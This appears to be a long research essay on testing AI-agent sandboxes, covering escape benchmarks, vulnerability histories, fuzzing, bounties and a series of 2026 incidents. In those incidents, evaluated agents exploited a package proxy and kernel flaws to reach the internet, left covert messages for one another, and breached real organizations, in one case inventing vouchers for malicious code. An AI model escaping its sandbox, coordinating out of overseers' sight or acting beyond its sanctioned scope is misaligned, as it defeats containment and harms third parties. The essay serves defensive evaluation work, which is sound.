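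The network challenges use weaker proof. The container holds a secret in a file, and the agent has to send the secret to an outside server that echoes it back. The scorer then checks for the secret in the agent's output. Based on the documentation, an agent could apparently pass by reading the file and printing the secret without sending it anywhere. A log on the receiving server would be better evidence that data had left the container.

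Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11 of the 15 challenges, with prompts that included hints about techniques. Its four failures had different causes. One challenge uses a default container with no planted weakness, so failure is expected. Another requires the agent to find credentials in a cloud service that the test environment didn't include. A third is the challenge with missing build files, which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 also failed to solve. Only the fourth failure, on an escape that takes several steps, seems to reflect the challenge's difficulty.

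The SandboxBench challenge with the missing files gives the container an excess privilege that lets it load code into the kernel. SandboxEscapeBench has a scenario with the same excess privilege. GPT-5 failed the SandboxBench challenge but escaped in all five runs of the SandboxEscapeBench scenario. Anyone who had seen only the SandboxBench result might have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't exploit this misconfiguration.

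SandboxBench also does little to distinguish between models, at least when they get hints. GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, solved the same five escape challenges as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If even a small model can exploit most of these misconfigurations after a hint, it isn't safe to leave them open on the assumption that an agent is too weak to use them.

### Pairing an open sandbox with a closed one

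Both benchmarks mostly use weakened containers, so they provide little evidence about stronger boundaries. SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on hypervisors and hardware side channels. AgentEscapeBench's *Sandbox Families* describes a design that covers more kinds of sandbox, including gVisor, Firecracker, QEMU and Chromium's sandbox.

Most of these have a deliberately open configuration, which serves as a positive control, alongside the default one. In the open Firecracker configuration, for example, the microVM has direct access to a disk that holds the host's flag. The default configuration has no such disk, so reaching the flag requires a real escape. The project has disabled tests that it hasn't validated, including a whole group whose proof checks had never had a positive control.

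AgentEscapeBench also separates finding an escape from verifying it. The agent explores inside a VM and saves its final exploit as a file. The scorer then shuts that VM down and runs the file in a fresh one, so nothing the agent changed while exploring can affect the final check. A team could rerun the exploit from each successful run, so a capability test would also produce a new boundary test for the suite.

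### Why saturation makes a suite both more necessary and less sufficient

After Mythos Preview's results, a team should assume that a frontier agent can use any published escape that works on the team's system. This assumption goes a little further than the evidence, which covers 18 escapes, but it is the sensible way to plan. Mythos Preview's lowest success rate in any scenario was one run in five. If that is its true rate and the runs are independent, the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs, and an evaluation can easily involve more.

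Known-escape suites have become more necessary as agents have become more skilled. When agents could exploit only simple misconfigurations, a team might leave an obscure runtime flaw unpatched for a few weeks and reasonably expect nothing to happen. Now the team has to check whether its sandbox has the flaw, because an agent may be able to exploit it.

Blocking every attack in a suite is also weaker evidence that a sandbox is secure than it used to be. In March 2026, a sandbox that blocked every scenario up to level 3 would have blocked nearly everything the tested agents had managed, so the benchmark roughly showed the limit of their ability. It can't show that limit for an agent that has solved all 18 scenarios. Blocking those 18 attacks is still worthwhile, but a team can't infer that the agent would fail to escape by other means.

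The change was also unusually quick. Marchand and colleagues note that scores on an earlier security benchmark, Cybench, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace.

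The best objection is that the 18 escapes are unusually easy to learn about. Most have been public for years, with detailed write-ups and working exploits that a model may have seen in training. Exploiting a bug soon after its disclosure, with no finished exploit to copy, could be much harder. *ExploitBench* (2026) provides some evidence for this from 41 published bugs in V8, Chrome's heavily defended JavaScript engine. In its May 2026 results, only one publicly available model ran arbitrary code, and only on one bug.

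But that gap may not last. In the same month, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for exploits and combine those blocks into complete attacks. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed at least as well as Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber evaluations. A team that delays a patch because no exploit is public yet is relying on models being unable to write one, and newer models seem increasingly able to.

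A private set of scenarios could help show how much agents' success depends on memorization. UK AISI has kept one for its own evaluations but doesn't seem to have published any scores from it. There also appear to be no public SandboxEscapeBench results for models newer than those in the revision. That is understandable for a saturated benchmark, but teams therefore lack a comparable measurement of the agents they now use.

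The argument also applies mainly to containers. Edera replayed the 18 scenarios against its own VMs, but this doesn't extend the argument to VMs, because the test covered only listed techniques and not what an agent might invent. It is not yet known whether frontier agents can use published hypervisor escapes as reliably as container escapes, but it would be unwise to assume they can't.

### Agents that nobody told to escape

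SandboxEscapeBench instructs its agents to break out, but most real tasks don't. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested at Anthropic whether agents with ordinary instructions would ignore an opening they could use. They gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and left something outside the sandbox that would help to finish the work.

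Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, each with a misconfiguration or public vulnerability meant to be easy to find. Some tasks cannot be finished from inside the sandbox. The prompts may stress urgency or call for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026).

Recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they then used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, did so in 12.7% and 25.8% of scenarios, respectively. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or less, according to the Anthropic announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether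 AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

Anthropic says these rates don't estimate how often agents leave sandboxes in real use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be tempting. The rates do show that an agent may try to exploit a weakness without being asked, so a team can't treat a known escape as harmless just because the agent's task has nothing to do with security.

The improvement between models is harder to interpret. Anthropic credits part of it to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's low rate. The models also often suspected they were being tested. Anthropic detected this suspicion in 67% of Sonnet 5.5's scenarios and, as Infobae reports, can't tell whether it was why the models stayed inside.

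## Vulnerability records and open-ended searches: what a fixed list leaves out

Frontier agents can exploit published escapes, so leaving an old one open is risky. How well blocking old escapes protects a team depends on how closely new flaws resemble them. Vulnerability records give some evidence about this, and a rough idea of what a fixed list leaves out. People can look for those missing escapes only with open-ended searches.

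### Fixes that fail and flaws that return

A test can remain useful after every supported version includes the fix, because later changes can reintroduce the flaw. Stone (2022), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were found to be exploiting it in 2022. Anyone still running a good test for the original flaw would probably have noticed its return in 2016.

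Flaws also recur as variants, which repeat an earlier mistake or get around its fix. Stone reported that variants made up 25% of the zero-days known to have been exploited in 2020. Stone (2022) counted 18 exploited zero-days by mid-June 2022. Nine were variants of already patched flaws, according to Dark Reading's *18 Zero-Days Exploited So Far in 2022* (2022), and four of those nine derived from zero-days of the previous year. For all of 2022, TechTarget's *Google 41 zero day vulnerabilities exploited in 2022* reports that 17 of the 41 exploited zero-days were variants.

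These shares cover exploited zero-days in general, not sandbox escapes, and they can't be applied to Google's later totals. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives a 2021 total of 106, whereas the earlier series had 69.

The shares are a reason to take old flaws seriously, but a test for an old flaw won't necessarily catch a variant, because it replays only the original attack. In September 2024, for example, NVIDIA released a fix for a container escape flaw in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. In *CVE-2025-23359*, Yupeng (2025) disclosed a bypass of that fix that affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.3. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also calls the fix incomplete and says it left systems potentially vulnerable to escapes.

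Suppose a team had tested its patched toolkit before anyone published the bypass. The patch would have blocked the original attack, and the same attack would have worked on an unpatched machine. The suite would have recorded a block by the intended control, but an attacker could still have escaped using the bypass. A positive control can't reveal this kind of false pass, because the test itself works. Once the bypass is public, the team should add a test for it and keep the original, since a later rewrite could undo either fix.

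The container runtime runc has a longer history of repeated mistakes. In their comparison of five sandbox products, Andronchik and Lokhmakov class 13 of runc's 16 published flaws as escapes. At least three of the older ones came from race conditions in how runc sets up a container's file systems. In November 2025, runc's developers disclosed three more of the same kind on one day. One of the 2023 flaws was a regression, which a retained test might have caught before release.

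A fix can also introduce a new flaw. Bitdefender relays the case of a Linux developer whose fix for a deadlock in networking code created a different bug that lasted 19 years.

### Turning old escapes into new tests

A team can generate its own variants of known escapes instead of waiting for someone to publish them. AlHamdan and Staicu (2023) did this in *Sanddriller* for JavaScript sandboxes, most of which confine untrusted code within a running program instead of a container. They studied 27 known escapes and found that nine shared a pattern. Their tool combined that pattern with 46,606 ordinary test programs, making up to five variants of each program.

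The tool ran the programs in six sandboxes and checked whether the code inside had obtained anything that belonged to the host. If so, the tool tried to use what the code had obtained to reach outside, so an alarm meant that something had crossed the boundary. The runs took about 17 hours and produced 115,085 alarms. Most of the alarms came from a handful of causes, and the researchers reported 13 distinct problems.

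The added pattern probably helped. In one set of runs on vm2, the most popular of the sandboxes, the original programs raised one alarm and the variants raised 13. Up to five alarms from the variants would be unsurprising, because a variant usually triggers any alarm that its original did. But several alarms may share a cause, and AlHamdan and Staicu concede that the pattern may overfit the escapes they studied.

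The researchers also tried the new escapes by hand on SandTrap, a sandbox that the tool had never tested and that had no published flaws, and three worked. They concluded that independent developers tend to make the same mistakes. A container suite could therefore adapt each old runtime escape to other runtimes, instead of marking it as not applicable wherever the original software is missing.

### How long flaws stay hidden

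In these counts, at least half of the exploited zero-days weren't variants of a listed flaw. Some flaws of this kind exist for years before anyone finds them. A Pebblebed analysis of about 125,000 Linux kernel bugs measured the time from the change that introduced each bug to the change that fixed it. The average was 2.1 years and the longest was 20.7. According to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, developers found 86.5% within five years, so roughly 17,000 lasted longer.

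The true average is probably longer, since the data include only bugs that someone has found. A bug introduced in 2022 that stays hidden until 2035 isn't in the data yet. For the same reason, I would discount the analysis's most encouraging result, that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022.

 

The 0% also looks like an artefact, because the analysis relies on tags in which developers name the change that caused a bug, and few developers seem to have used them in 2010.

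The data also don't show whether escapes stay hidden longer than other bugs. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* reports that only 158 of the bugs had CVE numbers. That can't be a full count of the security flaws, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 kernel CVEs in the two years to May 2026 alone. Perhaps the analysis recognized a CVE only when the text of the fix mentioned its number.

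Serious flaws can last a long time. Root.cz's *Kritická chyba v implementaci TCP ohrožuje linuxové jádro* describes one in the Linux kernel's networking code dating from version 4.4, released in January 2016. The kernel's vulnerability team rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had built a working exploit that ran commands with full administrator privileges on servers using an optional networking feature.

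### How long fixes take to arrive

After disclosure, an operator may still have to wait for a fix. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reports a flaw that let code in a VM read and change the host's memory. Linux distributions had no fixed kernels ready when the article appeared, so the article passed on advice to switch off the affected feature. A suite updated with a test for the flaw could have confirmed that this workaround was effective.

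Longer delays tend to occur further down the supply chain. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw, with one exception that took 26 days. But Arrakis, a sandbox product built on Cloud Hypervisor, had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days and missed 12 releases, including fixes for two serious flaws. The self-hosted version of E2B had gone 399 days without changing its default version of Firecracker.

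The maintainers of Ubuntu's 2024 long-term release judged the fixes for the three runc escapes of November 2025 too intrusive to add to the standard runc package, but fixed a separately packaged version. Two machines running that release could therefore give different results in the same test, depending on which runc package was installed.

gVisor's developers work in a different order. For four recent flaws, they shipped the fix between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared. An operator who updated regularly had the fix long before the disclosure. An operator who didn't was running flawed code while anyone could read the fix in the public repository, and a suite drawn from CVE records would have had no test for it.

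These delays are a good reason to run a suite on the deployed product. The engine's developers may have fixed a flaw a year ago, but the fix doesn't protect a product that still includes the old version.

### The surge of disclosures in 2026

Keeping a list complete became much harder in 2026. Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports that the number per release passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. TechSpot (2026) credits AI tools with finding most of the recent flaws. In July, the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026).

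The rise doesn't mean that Linux became several times less secure. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who charted the figures, confirmed that they count flaws fixed in each release, not those introduced by it. The kernel team also assigns CVEs to any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes the news site Phoronix as saying that most of the CVEs are lower-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers.

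Comparing the number of tests in a suite with the number of kernel CVEs isn't a useful measure of coverage, because many of these flaws can't be reached from inside a sandbox or wouldn't let code escape. For example, 100 kernel tests would equal a fifth of the CVE count for one of the earlier releases but only a fifteenth of the count for Linux 7.2. A team should choose its tests based on which components the sandboxed code can reach.

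Testing can't replace prompt updates at this pace. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, argued that reviewing each flaw individually was becoming impractical and suggested weekly updates across all machines as one option. Kroah-Hartman (writing as Greg KH, 2026) replied in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the kernel wasn't special in this respect. If a team updates every week, it can run a few known-escape tests to spot-check that the updates reached the sandbox.

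### Five engines compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov made the most detailed attempt to judge sandboxes without replaying escapes. They compared five engines (the software that does the isolating) and a product built on each. They assumed a single operator running hostile code on its own machine, and left out side channels and attacks between customers. The table gives some of their results, with CVEs for the two years to 20 May 2026.

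| Engine and product | Boundary | Risky features reachable (of 14) | CVEs | Escape-class CVEs | Public fuzzing | Product's engine current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc (Daytona) | Container | 11 | 4 | 4 | Two narrow targets | Yes, by default |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 3 | 0 | Continuous | Yes |
| Firecracker (E2B) | MicroVM | 7 | 2 | 2 | None | No, if self-hosted |
| Cloud Hypervisor (Arrakis) | MicroVM | 12 | 2 | 1 | 18 targets, compiled but not run | No |
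| libkrun (Microsandbox) | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | None | Yes |

The two Firecracker flaws from 2026 overturned the researchers' earlier assumption that Firecracker had no published hypervisor escape. One could corrupt memory in the program that runs the VM, and the other could overwrite files on the host. Neither advisory included a demonstration of code taking over the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call these Firecracker's first escape-class flaws, but their own history also lists a potential escape from before 2021, so it would be more accurate to call them the first in the two-year window.

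Firecracker had these flaws even though its system-call filter was the tightest the researchers measured, with 55 permitted calls against 84 for gVisor.

The CVE counts are too small to support a ranking. Andronchik and Lokhmakov nevertheless rank the engines on this measure, placing Cloud Hypervisor, with one potential escape, above gVisor, with none. A team concerned mainly with escapes would reasonably prefer the opposite order. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's refusal to combine the measures into one overall score is better justified.

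The counts also omit dangerous settings. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that disables Docker's default system-call filter. This setting has no CVE number because Daytona's developers chose it, and updating runc wouldn't change it. A configuration check or an attack test on the product could find it immediately.

### When few published flaws mean little

libkrun's record of zero CVEs could mean that it has no serious flaws, that its developers fixed some without requesting CVE numbers, or that nobody has looked very hard. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the last is most likely. They found no public fuzzing and no academic study of libkrun, which has about 72,000 lines of code, so they left it out of the CVE ranking.

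JavaScript sandboxes offer a small test of this reasoning. AlHamdan and Staicu found 15 known escapes for vm2, which had about 3.5 million weekly downloads, and suggest that its popularity may explain the high number. They found no published advisories for the five sandboxes built on stronger isolation features, such as separate processes. They had expected these five to withstand most attacks, but when they examined them, they found serious weaknesses in two, and both received CVE numbers.

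A project may also have a low CVE count because it fuzzes its code continuously and fixes many flaws before anyone assigns them a CVE. Its record then contains mostly flaws the fuzzer missed. There is no public evidence that a fuzzer found any of gVisor's three recent CVEs, as one would expect whether its fuzzer worked well or found nothing.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing what search produced the record. A handful of flaws found in ten years of public fuzzing would be mildly reassuring, but a record of zero flaws is hardly evidence at all without any information about the search.

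### Fuzzing

When a fuzzer finds nothing, the result applies only to the inputs it can generate, the code it runs and the failures it can detect, and each of these limits has caused fuzzers to miss real flaws.

KernelGPT illustrates the first limit. It used a language model to write 532 new system-call descriptions for syzkaller, the main Linux kernel fuzzer, which could not test those calls properly without them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that the new descriptions led to the discovery of 24 previously unknown bugs.

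Cloud Hypervisor illustrates the second. Its developers had written 18 fuzzing targets, including one for the simulated disk, but their automated checks compiled the targets and never ran them. In 2026, a researcher from the Qubes OS security team found a potential escape in the simulated disk through a manual audit. Running the disk target might have found it sooner, though nobody has shown that it would have.

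The third limit is easy to overlook because many fuzzers look for crashes, and an escape from a JavaScript sandbox can leave the program running normally. AlHamdan and Staicu also checked for crashes and memory errors, but these checks found few problems and missed the escapes.

A fuzzing report should name the version and component tested, the running time, the code coverage and what counted as a failure. It should also include a positive control. AlHamdan and Staicu, for example, ran their tool on every known exploit they had collected, and it detected the underlying problem in all of them.

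The tool found no escapes from a sandbox called ses, but about 60% of the test runs there ended in an error or a timeout, and those runs may have tested little. The share was almost the same for vm2, where the tool did find escapes, so the failed runs alone don't explain the difference. The result is therefore modest evidence in favor of ses's design, which prevents code from altering built-in objects.

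Sheer volume is a poor measure of effort. The tool made relatively few checks in another sandbox, realms-shim, yet it found serious escapes there.

### Bounties

A bounty pays outsiders to break a system. Google has run two relevant to sandboxes, kernelCTF for the Linux kernel and kvmCTF for the KVM hypervisor. Entrants attack a system Google has set up and prove success by capturing a flag. A valid claim is strong evidence that the attack works, because entrants can't get the flag otherwise.

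An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that nobody submitted a valid entry on the terms offered. The organizer may not know how many people tried or how long they spent. Someone with a working escape might sell it elsewhere, keep it, or decide that the prize isn't worth the work of writing a reliable exploit.

A bounty's result is more informative if the organizer publishes the reward, the exact configuration, how long the bounty was open and the number of failed submissions. Its interpretation also depends on whether the rules accept recently disclosed flaws. If they do, a successful claim may show only that the target was slow to receive a patch. If they require a zero-day, an unclaimed prize is no evidence that the target resists older attacks. A suite of known escapes is a cheaper way to check that.

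Even a large bounty covers only the organizer's configuration. A team that adds a shared directory or a graphics processor to its own VM exposes more code, which the entrants may never have attacked.

### Searches by AI agents

AI agents make open-ended searches cheaper and allow better records of the effort involved. Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that OpenAI searched the Linux kernel in October 2026 and found 948 ways to gain higher privileges and 219 information leaks, all with working demonstrations. The search used about $1.2 million worth of tokens, or roughly $1,000 per flaw. Not all of these flaws would be escapes, since a container's filters may block access to the vulnerable code.

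In October, GPT-5.6 Cyber found about five times as many privilege escalations as GPT-5.6 Sol had found in July, even though developers had been patching the kernel in between. The July search was therefore far from exhaustive. Part of the difference may come from a larger budget or better instructions, so a report should include both along with the model's name. It should also include whether the agent had the source code, how many attempts it made and how many ended in refusals.

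In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, a post for the security company Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) reports that an agent escaped an ordinary VM first through disclosed flaws and then, after updates, through flaws that included zero-days. A fixed suite can help only with the disclosed flaws.

If an agent finds no escape, the result applies only to that model, budget and setup. A second search with the same model adds less than it seems to, because both searches probably have the same blind spots. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* describes researchers using the same AI tools and reporting the same kernel bugs in parallel. Reports to the kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day.

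This overlap also means that others may already know about a flaw that is missing from public lists. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, accidentally sent reports of several unpatched kernel flaws to a public mailing list. According to Root.cz's *Zero Day Initiative omylem zveřejnil nezáplatované chyby jádra v LKML*, someone else had reported one of them to the kernel's developers the week before. A team that finds an escape and delays fixing it should assume that others can find it too.

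### What a proof covers

Of these methods, only formal verification can rule out attacks nobody has tried. It proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. For a sandbox, the property might be that code inside can never obtain an object belonging to the host. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no new attack can break that property.

Problems with such proofs usually lie in their assumptions. The proof of seL4 left out timing, so it did not cover Spectre. ADsafe, an early JavaScript sandbox, relied on a separate program called JSLint to reject dangerous code before it ran. Earlier researchers had used a formal analysis to find bugs in ADsafe. Later versions of JSLint stopped making the necessary checks, and AlHamdan and Staicu's tool then raised alarms in about half of its ADsafe runs. A proof that assumed those checks would still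 be valid, but it would no longer apply to the software in use.

Other sandboxes had a similar problem with a component of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers. Their developers assumed they could make the component safe by wrapping every object that crossed the sandbox boundary. AlHamdan and Staicu found a bug in Node.js that let an unwrapped object into the sandbox. Node.js's developers declined to treat the bug as a vulnerability because their documentation warned against using the component for untrusted code. Proving only the wrapping code correct would not have prevented the escape.

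Anyone who cites a proof should therefore state the property it proves, the version of the code it covers, and the components it assumes to be correct. A tester can check the proof's assumptions on the deployed machine, such as that a filter is active or a device is absent, and can run known escapes against the hardware and software that the proof doesn't cover.

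## The 2026 evaluation incidents: which tests would have caught them

Between July 21 and August 7, 2026, a series of disclosures described AI agents that had reached real systems from inside cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents offer a rare chance to compare known-escape suites with actual failures. The question for each incident is which test, run the day before, would have failed, showing that the boundary was open. A fair answer uses only what the team could have known at the time, since the right test is easy to write after reading the incident report.

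### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, in containers without direct internet access. Agents could still install software through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted as a proxy for public package registries. In July, agents exploited zero-days in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the benchmark's solutions. Using exposed credentials and further flaws, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21.

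OpenAI later published a technical report, which gives these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package service |
| June 26 | Agents use another flaw to become administrators of the service |
| July 5 | Responders find the compromise and take the service offline |
| July 6 | A rebuilt service starts, with the vulnerable paths blocked |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
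| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 9 | Two agents gain administrator rights in the VM around their containers |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Agents leave a container through a published kernel flaw, and OpenAI starts stopping the runs |

### What a suite would have reported on July 7

By July 7, OpenAI could have built two tests from its own recent experience. The first would have replayed the June compromise and almost certainly passed, because responders had removed the shared login that the attack started from and blocked the paths it used. On July 9, agents found another way to make the rebuilt service issue login tokens, but their attempts to gain administrator rights failed until July 13, when they used a new zero-day. A suite would therefore have correctly recorded a block by the intended control, but agents would still have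 reached the internet the next day.

The second test would have repeated the technique agents used to reach the internet in May, when they got the package service to send requests for them. It is harder to say whether the sandbox would have passed this test. OpenAI had restricted the kinds of request agents could make to the service, which may have closed that route. OpenAI also calls the July flaw "separate" and "previously unknown", which suggests that the old technique no longer worked.

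But this description directly follows the account of the June compromise, so "separate" may mean only that the July flaw differed from the June one. The flaw could also have been "previously unknown" even if agents had used it since May, provided nobody had identified it and reported it to JFrog. The July route, like the May one, made the service fetch things from outside. OpenAI doesn't say whether agents in July were using the May flaw, a variant of it or something new.

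The only direct evidence is from July 6, when three requests to outside addresses through the rebuilt service returned an error code that means "bad request". OpenAI doesn't say who sent them or whether they resembled the May technique. A suite that checked only whether a request got out would have recorded all three as blocked. The agents got out about 35 hours later. The three errors make a pass on July 7 slightly more likely than a failure.

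The team could have run a broader test by setting up a server outside the sandbox, sending it every kind of request that the package service accepted, and checking the server's log for any that arrived. This might have found the July route if one unusual request was enough, but probably not if the route took several steps in the right order. Such a test is closer to an open-ended search than to a replay of known escapes.

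### Forty days with the boundary open

A test written in May would have been most useful long before July 7. Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents had gained disallowed internet access and were leaving one another messages in the package service. A recorded escape counts as known even if nobody has published it. A daily test based on this observation would presumably have kept failing until July 5, because agents continued to send requests through the service in June.

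The internal research model behind most of the July activity was also in training during those forty days, while the route was open. OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings and using tools it wasn't supposed to have. A model that had never found the route in training might have been less inclined to look for one in July. This is speculative, but it is a reason to run escape tests on training environments as well as evaluation environments.

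A failing test helps only if somebody acts on it. On June 27, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and they might have responded the same way to a failing test.

The message board also shows that replaying a known escape can miss a variant of it. Agents wrote their notes in files before the rebuild and in folder names after it. On July 7, the sandboxes might have passed a test that tried to leave the old kind of file but failed one that checked whether one sandbox could leave anything for another to read. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand what the message board was, so they had no reason to ask for either test.

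### A published escape outside the sandbox

OpenAI doesn't explain how the two agents gained administrator rights in the surrounding VM on July 9, so readers can't tell from the published account whether a suite of container escapes would have caught the weakness. Passing such a suite wouldn't have prevented the first contact with the internet, which came a day earlier.

The second of those agents then tried to reach the internet from the VM, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got around them through the package service, a permitted service that offered a way past both layers of isolation between the agent and the internet.

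The incident that best fits a known-escape suite happened on July 19 and played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. Agents noticed that a machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw. They downloaded an exploit, adapted it, and used it to escape a container and take over the machine. If the suite had included a test for that flaw by July 18, running it that day would have shown that the container could be escaped. OpenAI doesn't say how long the flaw had been public.

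Even in this case, a team could easily have missed the vulnerability. The container belonged to the package service, so a suite that ran only inside the agents' own sandboxes would not have tested that machine. The agents also had to customize the exploit for their target, so a suite that replayed the public version unchanged might have reported a false pass. Checking the installed kernel against the advisory could still have revealed the vulnerability.

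### Irregular's open connection

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 required no escape technique. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but machines in the evaluation environment, which belonged to the testing company Irregular, had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

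Four of the six runs hit one organization, whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The test for this failure is about the simplest a suite can contain. The tester sends a request from inside the environment to an outside server and checks whether it arrives. Anthropic says careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April, so the test could have revealed the problem at least three months earlier.

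Waiting for an agent to reveal the opening was a much worse way to find it. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, if runs were independent, a team would need about 70,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such incident. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection, so 1 in 23,500 isn't an escape rate. Even so, thousands of uneventful runs should give a team little comfort. Irregular reports a similarly low frequency, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says the trouble usually started after hundreds of turns.

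The tester would have had to send the request from the machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation, because Anthropic locates the open connection there. A request sent only from the agent's starting point might have missed some of those machines, so the test should run on every machine that the agent can take over.

The tester would also have needed to know the correct result. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Irregular says realistic evaluations sometimes need controlled internet access. An engineer who saw the request arrive might have thought everything was working. The test would have caught the problem only if the two companies had agreed beforehand that the request should fail.

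A check on names could also have helped, but with only one of the three incidents. Irregular normally confirms that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but it missed the domain in that incident. In the malicious package incident, by contrast, the fictional company's instructions named a package that didn't exist, so Claude could publish one under that name.

### One environment, three companies

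Two other AI developers soon reported incidents in Irregular's environment. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) said that a misconfiguration there had let its models reach the internet, and that one model had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. OpenAI said the incident involved neither a zero-day nor a sophisticated escape.

Meta followed on August 5. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it breached an undisclosed organization. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson said a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet".

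Press coverage tended to count by company. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), for example, presented Meta's disclosure as the latest in a series. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that all the later disclosures by its customers concern the same underlying issue as the July 30 disclosure. Anyone judging tests should therefore count one failed environment, because counting three would make an egress check look three times as useful as the evidence warrants.

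The accounts differ on how many scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Most likely, Irregular means the scenario with the clashing name, which takes up most of its post, and the open connection affected other scenarios too. Irregular also says that different models attacked the same real domain, so the companies' reports probably also cover some of the same victims.

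### UK AISI's deliberate connection

Between July 25 and 28, UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, disclosed on August 4. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

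No boundary test could have failed here. A test egress request would have gone through, as the staff expected. Tests of container escapes would have been irrelevant, because UK AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox.

OpenAI says that the task prompt named the networks that agents were to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how they could use the open internet. UK AISI had intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but no control enforced that limit and the prompt gave the agents only part of it.

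Telling the models the sandbox's rules might not have been enough. In Anthropic's Siren experiments, recent models rarely reached outside a sandbox once they knew its rules, but Mythos 5, an older model, had a poor record there. Willison found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the case. With the models' safety filters also off, the outcome didn't surprise him at all.

A written scope would also have given an egress test something to check. If UK AISI had decided that agents could do nothing online except download tools from a short list of sites, a test could have checked whether requests to other sites and uploads to listed ones failed. The distinction between downloading and uploading matters because the attempt on the open-source project took place on GitHub, an obvious source of tools. METR's network controls already make this distinction for GitHub, and UK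 AISI used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

### Kimi K3 and the site left open

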